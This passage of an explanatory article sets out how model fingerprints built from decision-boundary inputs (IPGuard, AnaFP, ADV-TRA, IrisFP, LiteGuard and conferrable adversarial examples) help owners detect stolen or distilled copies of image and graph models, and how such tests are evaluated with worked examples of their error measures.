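# Model fingerprinting against model theft: how it works, its record in image models, and its extension to graph neural networks

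## What is a model fingerprint, and what does it have to prove?

A model fingerprint is a set of inputs paired with the outputs that one particular trained model gives for them. The model's owner can use it to test whether another model is a copy. The test cannot prevent copying, but it can help in a dispute afterward.

Suppose a firm sells a service that identifies plant diseases from customers' photographs of leaves. A rival opens a similar but cheaper service, and the firm suspects that the rival copied its model. The firm can't look inside the rival's servers, so it can only open an account, send pictures and read the labels that come back, which researchers call black-box access. White-box access, where the examiner sees the model's structure and internal numbers, would make copying easier to detect. But Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023) observe in *Deep Intellectual Property Protection*,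 a survey of more than 190 contributions, that getting white-box access usually takes the help of an enforcement agency.

The model in this case is an image classifier. It passes a picture's pixel values through layers of arithmetic, whose constants (the weights) are set by training, and produces a score, or logit, for each class. The label is the class with the highest score. For one leaf the scores might be 4.1 for rust, 3.9 for mildew and 0.2 for healthy, so the classifier returns "rust" by a margin of 0.2. Brightening a few pixels shifts the scores, and at some point the mildew score equals and then exceeds the rust score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the label changes. Some services return the scores, or probabilities computed from them. Others return only the label, so outsiders can't see how narrow the margin was.

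Agreement on ordinary photographs is poor evidence of copying, since two good classifiers will both correctly label a rust-covered leaf "rust". The firm needs inputs on which accuracy alone would not explain agreement. Inputs near the decision boundary are good candidates. *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) builds on an earlier finding that these boundaries are highly specific to each model, even among models that share a training set.

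Cao, Jia and Gong (2021) describe fingerprinting as two functions in *IPGuard*, a scheme that takes its inputs from near the model's decision boundary. *Extract* takes the owner's model and produces the fingerprint. *Verify* takes the fingerprint and the suspect model, queries that model, and returns 1 for "probably a copy" or 0 for "not a copy". They sensibly treat a 1 only as a reason to collect other evidence and perhaps to sue.

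### How a model gets stolen

The simplest way to steal a model is to take its weights. Cao and colleagues list malware, insiders and side-channel attacks, which infer a model from traces left by the hardware that runs it. Sometimes the owner has already shared the weights. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) includes the case where an owner publishes a model for academic use and someone ignores the ban on commercial use. In early 2024, a language model by the French company Mistral leaked online under the name "Miqu". According to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*, the chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer and said the leaked copy carried a watermark.

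A thief who has the weights will probably alter them before using the model. Fine-tuning trains the model a little further, pruning deletes weights that contribute little, and compression stores weights at lower precision. Each step moves the decision boundary somewhat, and a thief can combine several. But much of the original model usually remains, and an examiner with white-box access to both models could compare their weights directly.

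In model extraction, a thief sends the owner's model many inputs, records the outputs, and trains a new network on the pairs, all without breaking into the owner's systems. The underlying technique, distillation, is often legitimate, and companies routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own large models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of drawing over 16 million exchanges from its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That September, three US government agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, named six companies in the advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) and said they had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) since at least late 2024. Much of the research on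 fingerprints concerns image classifiers rather than language models, but the method of theft is the same.

Extraction leaves no shared weights to compare. The thief's network can start from different random weights and may have a different number of layers, so none of its weights need correspond to any in the original. Even an examiner with access to both models would see no relation between their weights, because only the original's behaviour carries over. *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples* (Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum, 2019) explains why that behaviour might be recognisable. An honest developer trains a model to reproduce the true labels, while an extractor trains one to reproduce the owner's labels, and the two sets differ wherever the owner's model errs.

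Papers on fingerprinting use different terms for the models involved. The clearest come from *GROVE* (Waheed, Duddu and Asokan, 2024), a scheme for graph neural networks, which compute on linked records such as citations or purchases. The owner's model is the *target*, and the model under test is the *suspect*. A *surrogate* is a model derived from the target, whether by altering stolen weights or by training on the target's outputs. An *independent model* is one built without access to the target. The test has to determine whether the suspect is a surrogate or an independent model.

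Owners cannot simply shut these routes. Lukas and colleagues conclude that a provider that sells access cannot keep its users from deriving surrogates, because it has to answer their queries. Maini and colleagues add that extractors can disguise their queries as normal traffic, so blocking every form of theft would make the answers worse for legitimate customers. A fingerprint might still deter theft by making it less profitable, since a thief whose copy is later traced to the owner's model may be sued or lose the product built on it. That holds only if the thief expects the owner to find the copy and a court to accept the evidence.

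### Fingerprint and watermark

An owner can plant evidence in a model in advance instead of searching for it later. In one common method, which Cao and colleagues call label-based watermarking, the owner assigns labels to some odd images, such as abstract pictures, and adds them to the training data. The trained model then classifies a certain swirl of colour as "mildew", for example, and an honest rival would have no reason to train a model to do the same. Other watermarks put a pattern into the model's weights, and reading it requires white-box access.

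Either way, the owner changes the model, which can make it less accurate. Cao and colleagues cite a drop of 0.5% from embedding only 20 watermark images in a classifier for ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. They compare this with the 1% gained by moving from one well-known network design to its successor, which took much trial and error to develop. An owner also cannot watermark an old model that is too hard to retrain.

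To make a fingerprint in the strict sense, the owner finds and records inputs that produce distinctive outputs from the finished model. This embeds nothing in the model and leaves its weights unchanged, so its accuracy cannot fall.

A fingerprint gives the owner somewhat weaker evidence than a watermark does. Suppose a watermark consists of 20 images, each with a label drawn at random from ten classes. Any given independent model matches one such label with probability 1/10, and all 20 with probability 1 in 10²⁰. The owner of a fingerprint can't make this calculation, because the expected labels come from the target model itself. An independent model may give the same labels because it has similar training data or a similar design, or because an image labeled mildew really does look like mildew. In *Queries, Representation & Detection*, Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) note that fingerprinting,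 unlike watermarking, has no theoretical guarantee on false alarms, and they conclude that its soundness rests on strong experiments.

A fingerprint match is evidence that two models are related, but it doesn't show which came first. Anyone who holds a model, including a thief, can extract a fingerprint from it, so Sun and colleagues infer that fingerprints are better suited to an authority that audits models than to a lone developer. Waheed and colleagues propose that developers register their models to establish which came first. Before deployment, each developer computes a cryptographic commitment, a short code that no longer matches the model if anyone alters it, and obtains a secure timestamp for it. In a dispute, the *verifier*, a trusted third party that runs the test, rejects the claim unless the accuser's timestamp is earlier, so the scheme works only if developers register.

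Many papers use "fingerprint" both for a mark trained into a model and for behaviour that was there anyway. Readers therefore need to check whether a scheme requires the owner to change the model. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, divides fingerprints into "intrinsic" ones, which draw on a model's inherent characteristics, and "invasive" ones, which require changing it. *From Textual Outputs to Probabilistic Signatures* (2026) treats "invasive fingerprinting" as another name for watermarking. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) distinguishes fingerprints from watermarks and reserves "fingerprint" for behaviour already present in the trained model. Usage can vary even within one work. *Intellectual Property Protection for Deep Learning Model and Dataset Intelligence* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) first refers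 to embedding "watermarks or fingerprints" in models and later defines fingerprinting as non-invasive.

### Two firms, one dataset

Waheed and colleagues distinguish model ownership from dataset ownership using a case in which two firms license the same archive of labelled leaf photographs and each trains a classifier on it without any contact with the other. Under a claim of model ownership, the later model is not a copy, because the second firm derived nothing from the first firm's classifier. A test for dataset ownership would still flag the later model, because it learned from the same archive.

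The best-known test of dataset ownership is dataset inference, introduced by Maini and colleagues. Training tends to push the training examples away from the decision boundary, so a model has wider margins, on average, for pictures it trained on than for new pictures of the same kind. The owner measures the suspect model's margins on a sample of its own training set and on pictures outside it, then tests whether the difference is too large to be chance. On four image benchmarks, this method could support a claim of theft with more than 99% confidence while revealing only 50 training pictures.

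Dataset inference was designed for private data, where it detects a kind of theft that a model fingerprint should not. A thief who steals the photographs and trains a classifier from scratch has taken a valuable asset but has not used the target model, so a test of model ownership should come back negative. If both firms hold the data lawfully, dataset inference would flag a developer who has done nothing wrong. An owner therefore has to decide whether it is claiming theft of its data or of its model before it picks a test.

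The shared archive is also a hard test for any model fingerprint, because an independent model trained on the target's own data is the most likely to resemble it by accident. Waheed and colleagues trained their independent models on the target's data for this reason, and their surrogates on separate data. Godinot and colleagues describe less strict benchmarks, in which the innocent models are wholly unrelated to the target, for example because they were trained on another dataset. A low false alarm rate on such models is weak evidence that a fingerprint would avoid false alarms between two firms that bought the same archive.

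### What a good fingerprint must do

Cao and colleagues first require that the method not reduce the target model's accuracy, which a fingerprint in the strict sense never does. The method should also flag an exact copy of the model, which is easy when the same input always yields the same label. The remaining requirements of robustness, uniqueness and efficiency are hard to meet.

*Robustness* means that the test still flags the target after a thief has altered it. Yang and colleagues require this only for alterations that preserve performance. Some such limit is necessary, because a thief can erase any fingerprint by ruining the model. Lukas and colleagues counted an attempt to remove the fingerprint as a success only if the surrogate kept a test accuracy of at least 85.55% on CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes. A defence against extraction must also flag new networks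 trained on the target's outputs.

*Uniqueness* means that the test does not flag any independent model. In Yang and colleagues' formulation, every surrogate should give the expected label on each fingerprint input, and every independent model should give a different one. Nobody can check either condition in full, because both groups contain infinitely many possible models, so Yang and colleagues have the owner train a finite pool of each. A claim of uniqueness is therefore an extrapolation from the independent models in the pool to models trained by other people. The two conditions also conflict, because a test lenient enough to recognise a heavily altered copy is more likely to flag an independent model too.

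*Efficiency* covers the computing time needed to produce a fingerprint and the number of queries needed to check it. Production time matters because an owner who updates a classifier every month needs a new fingerprint each time. The number of queries matters because a rival's service may charge for them, and a long series of strange images may attract attention. Lukas and colleagues therefore add the requirement that a thief should not be able to recognise the fingerprint queries and evade the test.

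### Counting the errors

The simplest score is the *match rate*, the share of fingerprint inputs on which the suspect gives the expected output. If 44 of 50 inputs match, the match rate is 88%. The owner sets a threshold and declares any suspect that scores above it a copy. A researcher evaluates the test on models of known origin. The scores in this table are invented.

| Models of known origin | Match rates on a fingerprint of 50 inputs |
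|---|---|
| Four surrogates | 96%, 88%, 72%, 52% |
| Five independent models | 58%, 34%, 30%, 22%, 16% |

With the threshold at 50%, the test identifies all four surrogates but also wrongly flags the independent model that scored 58%. The *false positive rate*, the share of independent models wrongly declared to be copies, is one in five, or 20%. The *false negative rate*, the share of surrogates that the test misses, is zero. At a threshold of 70%, the test flags no independent models but misses the surrogate that scored 52%, so the false positive rate falls to zero and the false negative rate rises to 25%. The fingerprint itself does not determine the right threshold. Lukas and colleagues derived theirs from experiments, and on CIFAR-10 it ranged from 63% to 87%, depending on how much they let the fingerprint images differ from the originals.

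The choice of threshold is somewhat arbitrary, so researchers also use measures that do not depend on a single setting. *TPR@5%* is the share of surrogates detected (the true positive rate) when the threshold allows at most 5% of independent models to be wrongly flagged. With five independent models, one false accusation is a rate of 20%, so the threshold must be above 58%. At that level, three of the four surrogates are detected, giving a TPR@5% of 75%. Godinot and colleagues report this measure because a false accusation harms the owner who makes it.

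*AUC*, which Lukas and colleagues report, is the probability that a randomly chosen surrogate scores higher than a randomly chosen independent model. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation. The table gives 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the surrogate scores higher in all but one (52% against 58%), so the AUC is 0.95. This is high even though the test misses a quarter of the copies at the strict setting, because AUC covers every possible threshold, including lax ones that no careful accuser would choose. TPR@5% is therefore more informative in an ownership dispute.

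The reliability of both measures depends on how many models the researcher tested. If a test correctly clears all five independent models it is tried on, its true false positive rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. With 20 out of 20, the limit is about 14%. Even a true rate of 5% can be too high for an owner who screens a whole market. Among 100 rival services, two of them copies, such a test would flag about five independent models and at most two copies.

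## How does a fingerprint taken from a classifier's decision boundary work?

With IPGuard, the owner of a classifier takes ordinary pictures and alters each one until the classifier gives it a new label by a modest margin. The altered pictures and their new labels are the fingerprint. To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the altered pictures and counts how many labels match. The main design decision is how far past the decision boundary to push each picture, and several later schemes differ from IPGuard mainly in how they choose this distance.

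### How IPGuard finds its pictures

Random search would practically never find an input on the boundary, because exact ties between the two highest scores make up a negligible share of all possible images. Cao and colleagues therefore treat the search as a minimisation problem. They choose a starting picture, which the target assigns to some class i, and a second class j. They then look for a picture x that minimises

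max(0, Zᵢ(x) − Zⱼ(x) + k) + max(0, Zₜ(x) − Zᵢ(x))

Here Zᵢ and Zⱼ are the target's scores for the two chosen classes, Zₜ is the highest score among the other classes, and k is a number the owner sets in advance.

The first term stays positive until class j outscores class i by at least k. If k were zero, the search could stop at an exact tie, so k determines how far past the boundary the picture has to go. The second term is positive whenever a third class outscores i, which keeps the search from ending at a different boundary. When both terms reach zero, the target labels the picture j, class i is the runner-up, and their scores differ by at least k. This difference doesn't measure distance in pixels, but a picture with a larger score gap generally lies further from the boundary.

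The owner minimises the sum by gradient descent. Because the owner has the target's weights, it can calculate for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it slightly would lower the sum. It shifts all the pixels a little in the directions that lower the sum, recalculates, and repeats until the sum is zero or 1,000 rounds have passed. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, most pictures needed only a few rounds.

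For the leaf picture that scores 4.1 for rust, 3.9 for mildew and 0.2 for healthy, the owner might pick rust as i, healthy as j and 1 as k. The later scores in this table are invented.

| Stage | Rust (i) | Mildew | Healthy (j) | First term | Second term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 |
| Partway | 2.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| End | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

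Partway through, mildew now outscores rust, so the second term adds 0.4 to the sum. Further steps correct this. At the end, healthy leads rust by 1.1, more than the required 1, and mildew is third. The owner stores the picture with the label "healthy", although a person would probably still see a diseased leaf.

The owner repeats the search with other starting pictures and other pairs of classes, so that the fingerprint covers many parts of the boundary. Cao and colleagues used 100 pictures and found that increasing the number to 10,000 brought almost no improvement. They got the best results by starting with a training picture and choosing as j the class to which the target gave the lowest probability. They suspect that the boundary is more unusual there, but did not test this directly.

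To verify a suspect, the owner needs only its labels, from which it computes the match rate and compares it with a chosen threshold.

### Too close and too far

A picture that lies exactly on the boundary makes a poor fingerprint, because the slightest change to the weights can change its label. If a thief's fine-tuning lowers the healthy score by 0.2 and raises the rust score by 0.2, healthy's lead over rust shrinks by 0.4. A picture on which healthy led by 0.1 is then labeled "rust", while the picture on which it led by 1.1 keeps its label with a lead of 0.7.

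A larger k makes the fingerprint more robust, but a very large lead makes it less distinctive. To produce a lead that large in the target, the owner has to add features that also tend to raise the healthy score in other people's classifiers, so independent models begin to match the fingerprint.

Cao and colleagues tested two older ways of making adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 for comparison, and the results illustrate both failures. The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel in a single step, and its pictures tend to land far from the boundary. One independent model matched 78% of them, more than the 74% matched by one altered copy. The iterative version takes tiny steps and stops as soon as the label changes, so its pictures lie just past the boundary. No independent model matched more than 3% of them, but the most heavily altered copy matched only 9%.

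### IPGuard's results

Cao and colleagues fingerprinted one classifier for each of three collections of photographs: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (the same kind of small images, in 100 classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). They then altered each classifier in six ways that a thief might use:

- training the last layer further
- training all the layers further
- resetting the last layer to random weights and retraining it alone
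- resetting the last layer and retraining the whole network
- deleting the smallest weights and retraining
- deleting whole filters, the small pattern detectors in an image network, and retraining

They increased the deletions step by step for as long as the copy lost no more than 3% in accuracy.

The researchers trained 80 independent models for CIFAR-10 and another 80 for CIFAR-100. In each set, 50 had the target's architecture and training data and differed only in their random starting weights, which makes them a demanding test of uniqueness. The remaining 30 were two other kinds of neural network and random forests, which classify by combining many decision trees. The researchers lacked the computing power to train their own ImageNet models, so they used ten publicly available networks, none of which shared the target's exact architecture.

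On CIFAR-10, every copy matched the whole fingerprint except those that had lost a quarter or more of their filters. Among those, the match rate fell from 99% to 71% as the deletions increased. The closest independent model matched 9% of the fingerprint, so any threshold between 9% and 71% would have sorted all 95 suspects correctly. The gap was wider on the other two datasets.

Ordinary AUC cannot register the width of that gap. It equals 1 whenever every copy outscores every independent model, whether by 60 percentage points or by one. A wide gap matters because the owner has to fix a threshold before meeting the real suspects, who may score differently from the models in the experiment. Cao and colleagues therefore introduced ARUC, the area under the robustness-uniqueness curves:

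ARUC = ∫₀¹ min(R(θ), U(θ)) dθ

R(θ) is the share of copies that the test catches at threshold θ, and U(θ) is the share of independent models that it clears. ARUC is the smaller of the two at each threshold, averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1. A score near 1 means that almost any threshold would work. ARUC can be much lower than AUC. The four surrogates and five independent models in the invented example above have an AUC of 0.95 but an ARUC of only 0.46, because most thresholds either miss some copies or flag some independent models.

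The main baseline in these tests was the Carlini-Wagner method, a standard technique that searches for the smallest change to a picture that makes a classifier label it differently.

| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered copies tested | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Lowest match rate of a copy (IPGuard) | 71% | 99% | 90% |
| Independent models tested | 80 | 80 | 10 |
| Highest match rate of an independent model (IPGuard) | 9% | 2% | 1% |
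| ARUC, IPGuard | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| ARUC, Carlini-Wagner | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Time for 100 pictures, IPGuard | 38 seconds | 4 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| Time for 100 pictures, Carlini-Wagner | 5.6 hours | 8.5 hours | 34 hours |

The two methods separate the models about equally well, but on ImageNet IPGuard takes about 76 seconds per picture and Carlini-Wagner about 20 minutes. Carlini-Wagner is slower because it searches for the smallest change, which matters to an attacker who wants to fool people as well as the classifier. A fingerprint picture need not look untouched, so IPGuard skips this search. Its changes to the CIFAR-100 pictures were about twice as large as Carlini-Wagner's.

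Cao and colleagues report each method at the setting that gave it the highest ARUC on these same suspects, so an owner who has to choose k without knowing the suspects should expect a somewhat lower ARUC. The ten models correctly cleared on ImageNet are too few to rule out, at 95% confidence, a false positive rate as high as 26%. All the copies were altered versions of the target's own weights. Cao and colleagues lacked the resources to test extracted copies, and they name distillation as one way a thief might escape the test.

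IPGuard did much worse when researchers with competing methods tested it later. Yang and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.715 on CIFAR-10. IPGuard recognised pruned copies almost perfectly (0.999) but scored 0.741 on fine-tuned copies, whereas Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned copies had matched the entire fingerprint. The two experiments used different networks, and Yang and colleagues fine-tuned for 200 passes through the training data, which may have moved the boundary further. They may also have chosen a less favourable k. Either way, the near-perfect separation reported in 2021 depended on conditions that an owner cannot count on.

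### Calculating the distance

IPGuard finds one value of k by trial and error and uses it for every picture. AnaFP, which Yang and colleagues proposed in 2026, calculates a suitable distance for each picture.

The owner begins with training pictures that the target classifies with high confidence, assuming that independent models will also classify them correctly. For each picture, the Carlini-Wagner method finds the smallest change that moves it to the boundary. The owner then multiplies this change by a stretch factor τ greater than 1. A factor of 1.3, for example, moves the picture 30% further in the same direction, into the region where the target assigns a new label.

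Yang and colleagues derive a range in which the factor should lie:

1 + 2ε / (c·d) < τ < m / (2L·d)

In both bounds, d is the size of the smallest change.

The lower bound is meant to keep the fingerprint working after a thief alters the model. It assumes that no alteration changes any of the target's scores at the fingerprint picture by more than ε. In the worst case, the new label's score falls by ε and the old label's score rises by ε, so the new label must lead by more than 2ε to remain ahead. Past the boundary, this lead grows at a rate c per unit of distance, and the picture lies (τ − 1)·d beyond the boundary. Setting (τ − 1)·c·d greater than 2ε gives the lower bound. This step assumes that the lead grows linearly, which is only approximately true.

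The upper bound is there to ensure uniqueness. Suppose that every independent model scores the original picture's correct label at least m above any other label, and that each score changes by at most L per unit of distance. The stretched change has size τ·d, so the correct label's score can fall by at most L·τ·d and a competing label's score can rise by at most the same amount. If 2L·τ·d is smaller than m, every independent model keeps the correct label and therefore does not match the fingerprint.

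With invented values of d = 0.5, c = 8, ε = 0.4, m = 6 and L = 4, the factor must lie between 1.2 and 1.5. If L were 6, the upper bound would be 1, so no picture past the boundary could satisfy both conditions, and the owner would discard this one. In practice, ε depends on how far the picture is moved, so the lower bound changes with τ. AnaFP therefore tries 500 values of τ, keeps those that satisfy both bounds, and picks the one farthest from its nearer bound.

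The owner can compute c and d from the target alone. The other three quantities concern models that the owner has never seen, so Yang and colleagues estimate them from two pools of models. They estimate ε from six copies made by fine-tuning and distillation, and m and L from six independent models. The inequalities hold for other models only to the extent that those models resemble the twelve in the pools.

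Even within the pools, AnaFP had to relax its conditions. On CIFAR-10, requiring the bounds to hold for nearly all the independent models left no valid fingerprints. Using the median values of m and L instead produced 56 fingerprints and an AUC of 0.957. Because these are medians, about half of the six independent models have a smaller lead than the formula assumes, and about half have scores that change faster than it assumes. AnaFP kept the largest value of ε in the pool, so the relaxation weakens only uniqueness, the condition that protects innocent developers. The formula is still a reasoned way to choose a distance, but it no longer provides a guarantee, so the case for AnaFP rests on its test results.

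Yang and colleagues tested AnaFP on 120 copies and 120 independent models that they had not used to make the fingerprint. Its AUC was 0.957 on CIFAR-10, 0.893 on CIFAR-100 and 0.963 on handwritten digits, and it beat all six competing methods on each. On a set of protein graphs, its AUC was 0.926. On CIFAR-10 it detected altered copies well, with an AUC of at least 0.978 for every kind of alteration, but it scored only 0.756 on distilled copies. A variant that held every picture to the same margin, much as IPGuard does, performed worse, which supports setting the margin separately for each picture.

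AnaFP is also slower. Generating a fingerprint for a mid-sized image network took 33 minutes, compared with about one minute for IPGuard, not counting the time to train the models in the pools.

### Using more than one boundary

Even with a better distance, each picture is still a single probe of a single boundary. Xu, Wang and colleagues, in *United We Stand, Divided We Fall* (2024), argue that such probes are fragile and that two unrelated models may agree by chance along short stretches of a boundary. Their scheme, ADV-TRA, replaces the single picture with a trajectory, a chain of pictures that starts well inside one class and ends well inside another.

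The steps shrink as the chain approaches the boundary and lengthen again on the far side, so more of the pictures lie close to it. If a thief's alterations move the boundary a little, only the closest pictures change label. The owner then continues the chain from the second class into a third, and so on. Ten such crossings were enough for the classifiers with 100 and 1,000 classes. To check a suspect, the owner calculates the mutation rate, the share of pictures in the chain on which the suspect's label differs from the target's. A rate below 50% counts as a sign of copying. When Xu and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, only about 6% of the labels changed.

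IrisFP (Geng, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a scheme designed to improve robustness and uniqueness together, uses places where all the boundaries come close to each other. The owner alters a picture until the target assigns one class a modestly higher probability and divides the rest almost equally among the others. With ten classes, the favoured class might get 30% and each of the other nine about 8%, a lead of about 22 percentage points. A picture beside a single boundary might instead get 51% for one class and 47% for another, a lead of only 4 points. Geng and colleagues argue that the larger lead makes the label harder to change, and that the picture remains specific to the target because it is not deep inside any class.

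The owner next makes several slightly altered versions of each picture, each pushing the target model toward a randomly chosen class. The original and its variants form one composite fingerprint. To match, a suspect model must reproduce much of the group's pattern of labels, which an independent model is unlikely to do by chance.

In the last stage, the owner tests the composites on nine altered copies and nine independent models, and keeps those on which the two groups' match rates differ most relative to the spread within each group. Each remaining composite gets its own threshold, placed closer to the group whose match rates vary less. If the copies match 90% of a composite on average with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the independent models match 20% with a standard deviation of 20, the threshold is 67%. A suspect counts as a copy if it passes the threshold on enough composites.

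In the main experiments, each method could send 200 queries to a suspect. On a mid-sized network, IrisFP had the highest AUC on all five image collections:

| Image collection | IrisFP | Best of four earlier methods | IPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.893 | 0.799 | 0.675 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.916 | 0.806 | 0.654 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.940 | 0.845 | 0.721 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.854 | 0.820 | 0.471 |
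| Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced ImageNet) | 0.874 | 0.823 | 0.726 |

Geng and colleagues broke the results down by six modifications: fine-tuning, pruning, distillation, adversarial training, pruning followed by fine-tuning, and added noise followed by fine-tuning. IrisFP scored highest under all six on CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and Tiny-ImageNet. Its scores for fine-tuned and distilled copies were 0.953 and 0.927 on CIFAR-100, and 0.982 and 0.853 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10, it scored highest under four modifications and was slightly behind under fine-tuning and distillation.

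Adversarial training produced the largest differences between the methods. A thief who uses it continues to train the stolen model on a mixture of normal pictures and adversarial examples, which makes the model less sensitive to the changes that these fingerprints rely on. One of the earlier methods in the comparison, UAP, by Peng and colleagues (2022), uses a single pattern of changes that alters the label of many pictures. Another, AKH, by Godinot and colleagues, starts from unaltered pictures that the target misclassifies.

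| AUC after adversarial training | IPGuard | UAP | ADV-TRA | AKH | IrisFP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.511 | 0.346 | 0.025 | 0.531 | 0.929 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.621 | 0.677 | 0.338 | 0.221 | 0.758 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.612 | 0.716 | 0.158 | 0.203 | 0.816 |
| MNIST | 0.067 | 0.946 | 0.475 | 0.837 | 0.704 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.316 | 0.411 | 0.173 | 0.488 | 0.545 |

An AUC far below 0.5 means that the stolen models looked less like copies than the models that were not stolen did. IrisFP avoids this, but it scores lower than two older methods on MNIST and close to chance on Tiny-ImageNet.

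The comparison also favours IrisFP because the nine copies that Geng and colleagues used to select its fingerprints included fine-tuned, distilled and adversarially trained ones, which cover three of the six modifications. IPGuard has no such selection step. Removing parts of IrisFP shows how much this matters. On CIFAR-10, the pictures near the meeting point of the boundaries reach an AUC of only 0.691 by themselves, barely above IPGuard's 0.675. Selecting the best of them raises the AUC to 0.748. Composites with selection and one common threshold reach 0.812, and separate thresholds raise this to 0.893. Most of the improvement therefore comes from combining pictures and calibrating them on known models, and little comes from the new location.

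These schemes are hard to rank across papers. For ADV-TRA on adversarially trained copies of a CIFAR-10 classifier, the AnaFP experiments give an AUC of 0.742 and the IrisFP experiments give 0.025, although both used the same network design and the two papers have the same four authors. The IrisFP experiments did not include AnaFP, so the two methods' CIFAR-10 scores do not show which is better.

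The number of queries also affects how well a fingerprint works. In one IrisFP experiment, the AUC rose from 0.838 with 20 queries to 0.963 with 200 and hardly improved after that. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Boosting the Uniqueness of Neural Networks Fingerprints with Informative Triggers* that researchers usually evaluate fingerprints for robustness, which leaves open how accurately an owner could trace one model among many with few queries.

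### Training fewer models

AnaFP and IrisFP require the owner to train or collect other models before making a fingerprint. This can take more resources than making the fingerprint itself, especially in fields with few public models. The same four researchers address this problem in a third scheme, *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026), which they present as suitable for any kind of task.

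LiteGuard builds on an earlier method, MetaV, instead of looking for a decision boundary. In MetaV, the owner trains the fingerprint inputs together with a small neural network, called a verifier, that estimates from a suspect model's outputs how likely the model is to be a copy. MetaV needs many example models, because with only a few, the inputs and the verifier overfit to them and work poorly on new suspects.

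LiteGuard reduces that need in two ways. First, the owner saves snapshots of each model during training as extra examples. For the image classifier, the snapshots came from every 20th pass through the data between the 400th and the 600th. Earlier snapshots behave almost at random, and the last ones differ little from the finished model. Second, LiteGuard gives each input its own small verifier, which computes a weighted sum of the suspect's outputs and converts it to a number between 0 and 1. The owner trains each pair of input and verifier separately, so adding inputs does not increase the number of values that have to be fitted together. The final score is the average over 100 pairs. Because the verifiers use the outputs rather than a count of matching labels, the method suits models that have no labels, such as those that predict a quantity.

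In the main test the owner trained only one independent model and made no altered copies in advance. Yang and colleagues then tried the fingerprints on 91 copies and 100 independent models for each of five tasks.

| Task | Data | LiteGuard AUC | MetaV AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying images | CIFAR-100 | 0.936 | 0.676 |
| Predicting a property of proteins | CASP | 0.902 | 0.824 |
| Generating tables of data | California housing | 0.977 | 0.783 |
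| Predicting properties of molecules | QM9 | 0.803 | 0.598 |
| Generating time series | Weather records | 0.971 | 0.854 |

LiteGuard scored lowest on the molecule task, where the model is a graph neural network. It still scored higher there than GNNFingers, which was made specifically for such networks and reached 0.608.

Training on a single independent model is the hardest setting for MetaV, so the table overstates the gap between the two methods for an owner who can train more models. On the molecule task, MetaV reached 0.849 with ten trained models in each pool, about the same as LiteGuard with two (0.858). With 30, MetaV did slightly better than LiteGuard with five (0.944). LiteGuard's main advantage is therefore that it needs only about a fifth or a sixth as much training.

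The claim to work across tasks holds better for altered copies than for distilled ones. On the protein task, LiteGuard separated fine-tuned copies from independent models perfectly (AUC 1.000), but on distilled copies of the same model its AUC was 0.534, barely better than chance.

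## Can a fingerprint recognise a copy trained only on the model's answers?

An extracted surrogate shares no weights with the target and learns a new decision boundary from the target's answers alone. The surrogate can be almost as accurate as the target even though their boundaries differ slightly in many places.

A fingerprint picture that lies just past the target's boundary may therefore not cross the surrogate's. Lukas and colleagues measured this for IPGuard on CIFAR-10. On average, surrogates gave the expected label on 17.6% of the fingerprint pictures and independent models on 16.3%, and the AUC was 0.63.

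Between 2019 and 2022, four research teams looked for properties that a surrogate inherits from the model's answers. They tried shared mistakes, weaknesses common to the whole decision boundary, traces of the training data, and relations between outputs.

### Pictures that fool only the copies

Many adversarial examples transfer, meaning that a picture altered to fool one model also fools others trained for the same task. Such a picture is useless as a fingerprint because it would implicate everyone. Lukas and colleagues search for *conferrable* adversarial examples, to which the target and its surrogates give the same wrong label while independent models do not. They score each candidate as follows:

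Confer(S, R, x; t) = Transfer(S, x; t) × (1 − Transfer(R, x; t))

S is a set of surrogates, R is a set of independent models, and Transfer is the share of models in a set that give picture x the label t. If 90% of the surrogates and 30% of the independent models label a rusty leaf "healthy", the score is 0.9 × (1 − 0.3) = 0.63. The score reaches 1 only if every surrogate makes the mistake and no independent model does.

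To compute the score, the owner first trains 18 surrogates on the target's labels and 18 independent models on the true labels. The owner then combines all 36 into one network that averages the outputs of each group and multiplies the surrogates' average by one minus the independent models' average. As in IPGuard, the owner improves each picture by gradient descent. Two other terms in the objective move the target's answer away from its original label and keep the surrogates' answers close to the target's. The owner limits the size of the change to ε and keeps only pictures that score at least 0.95 on the 36 models.

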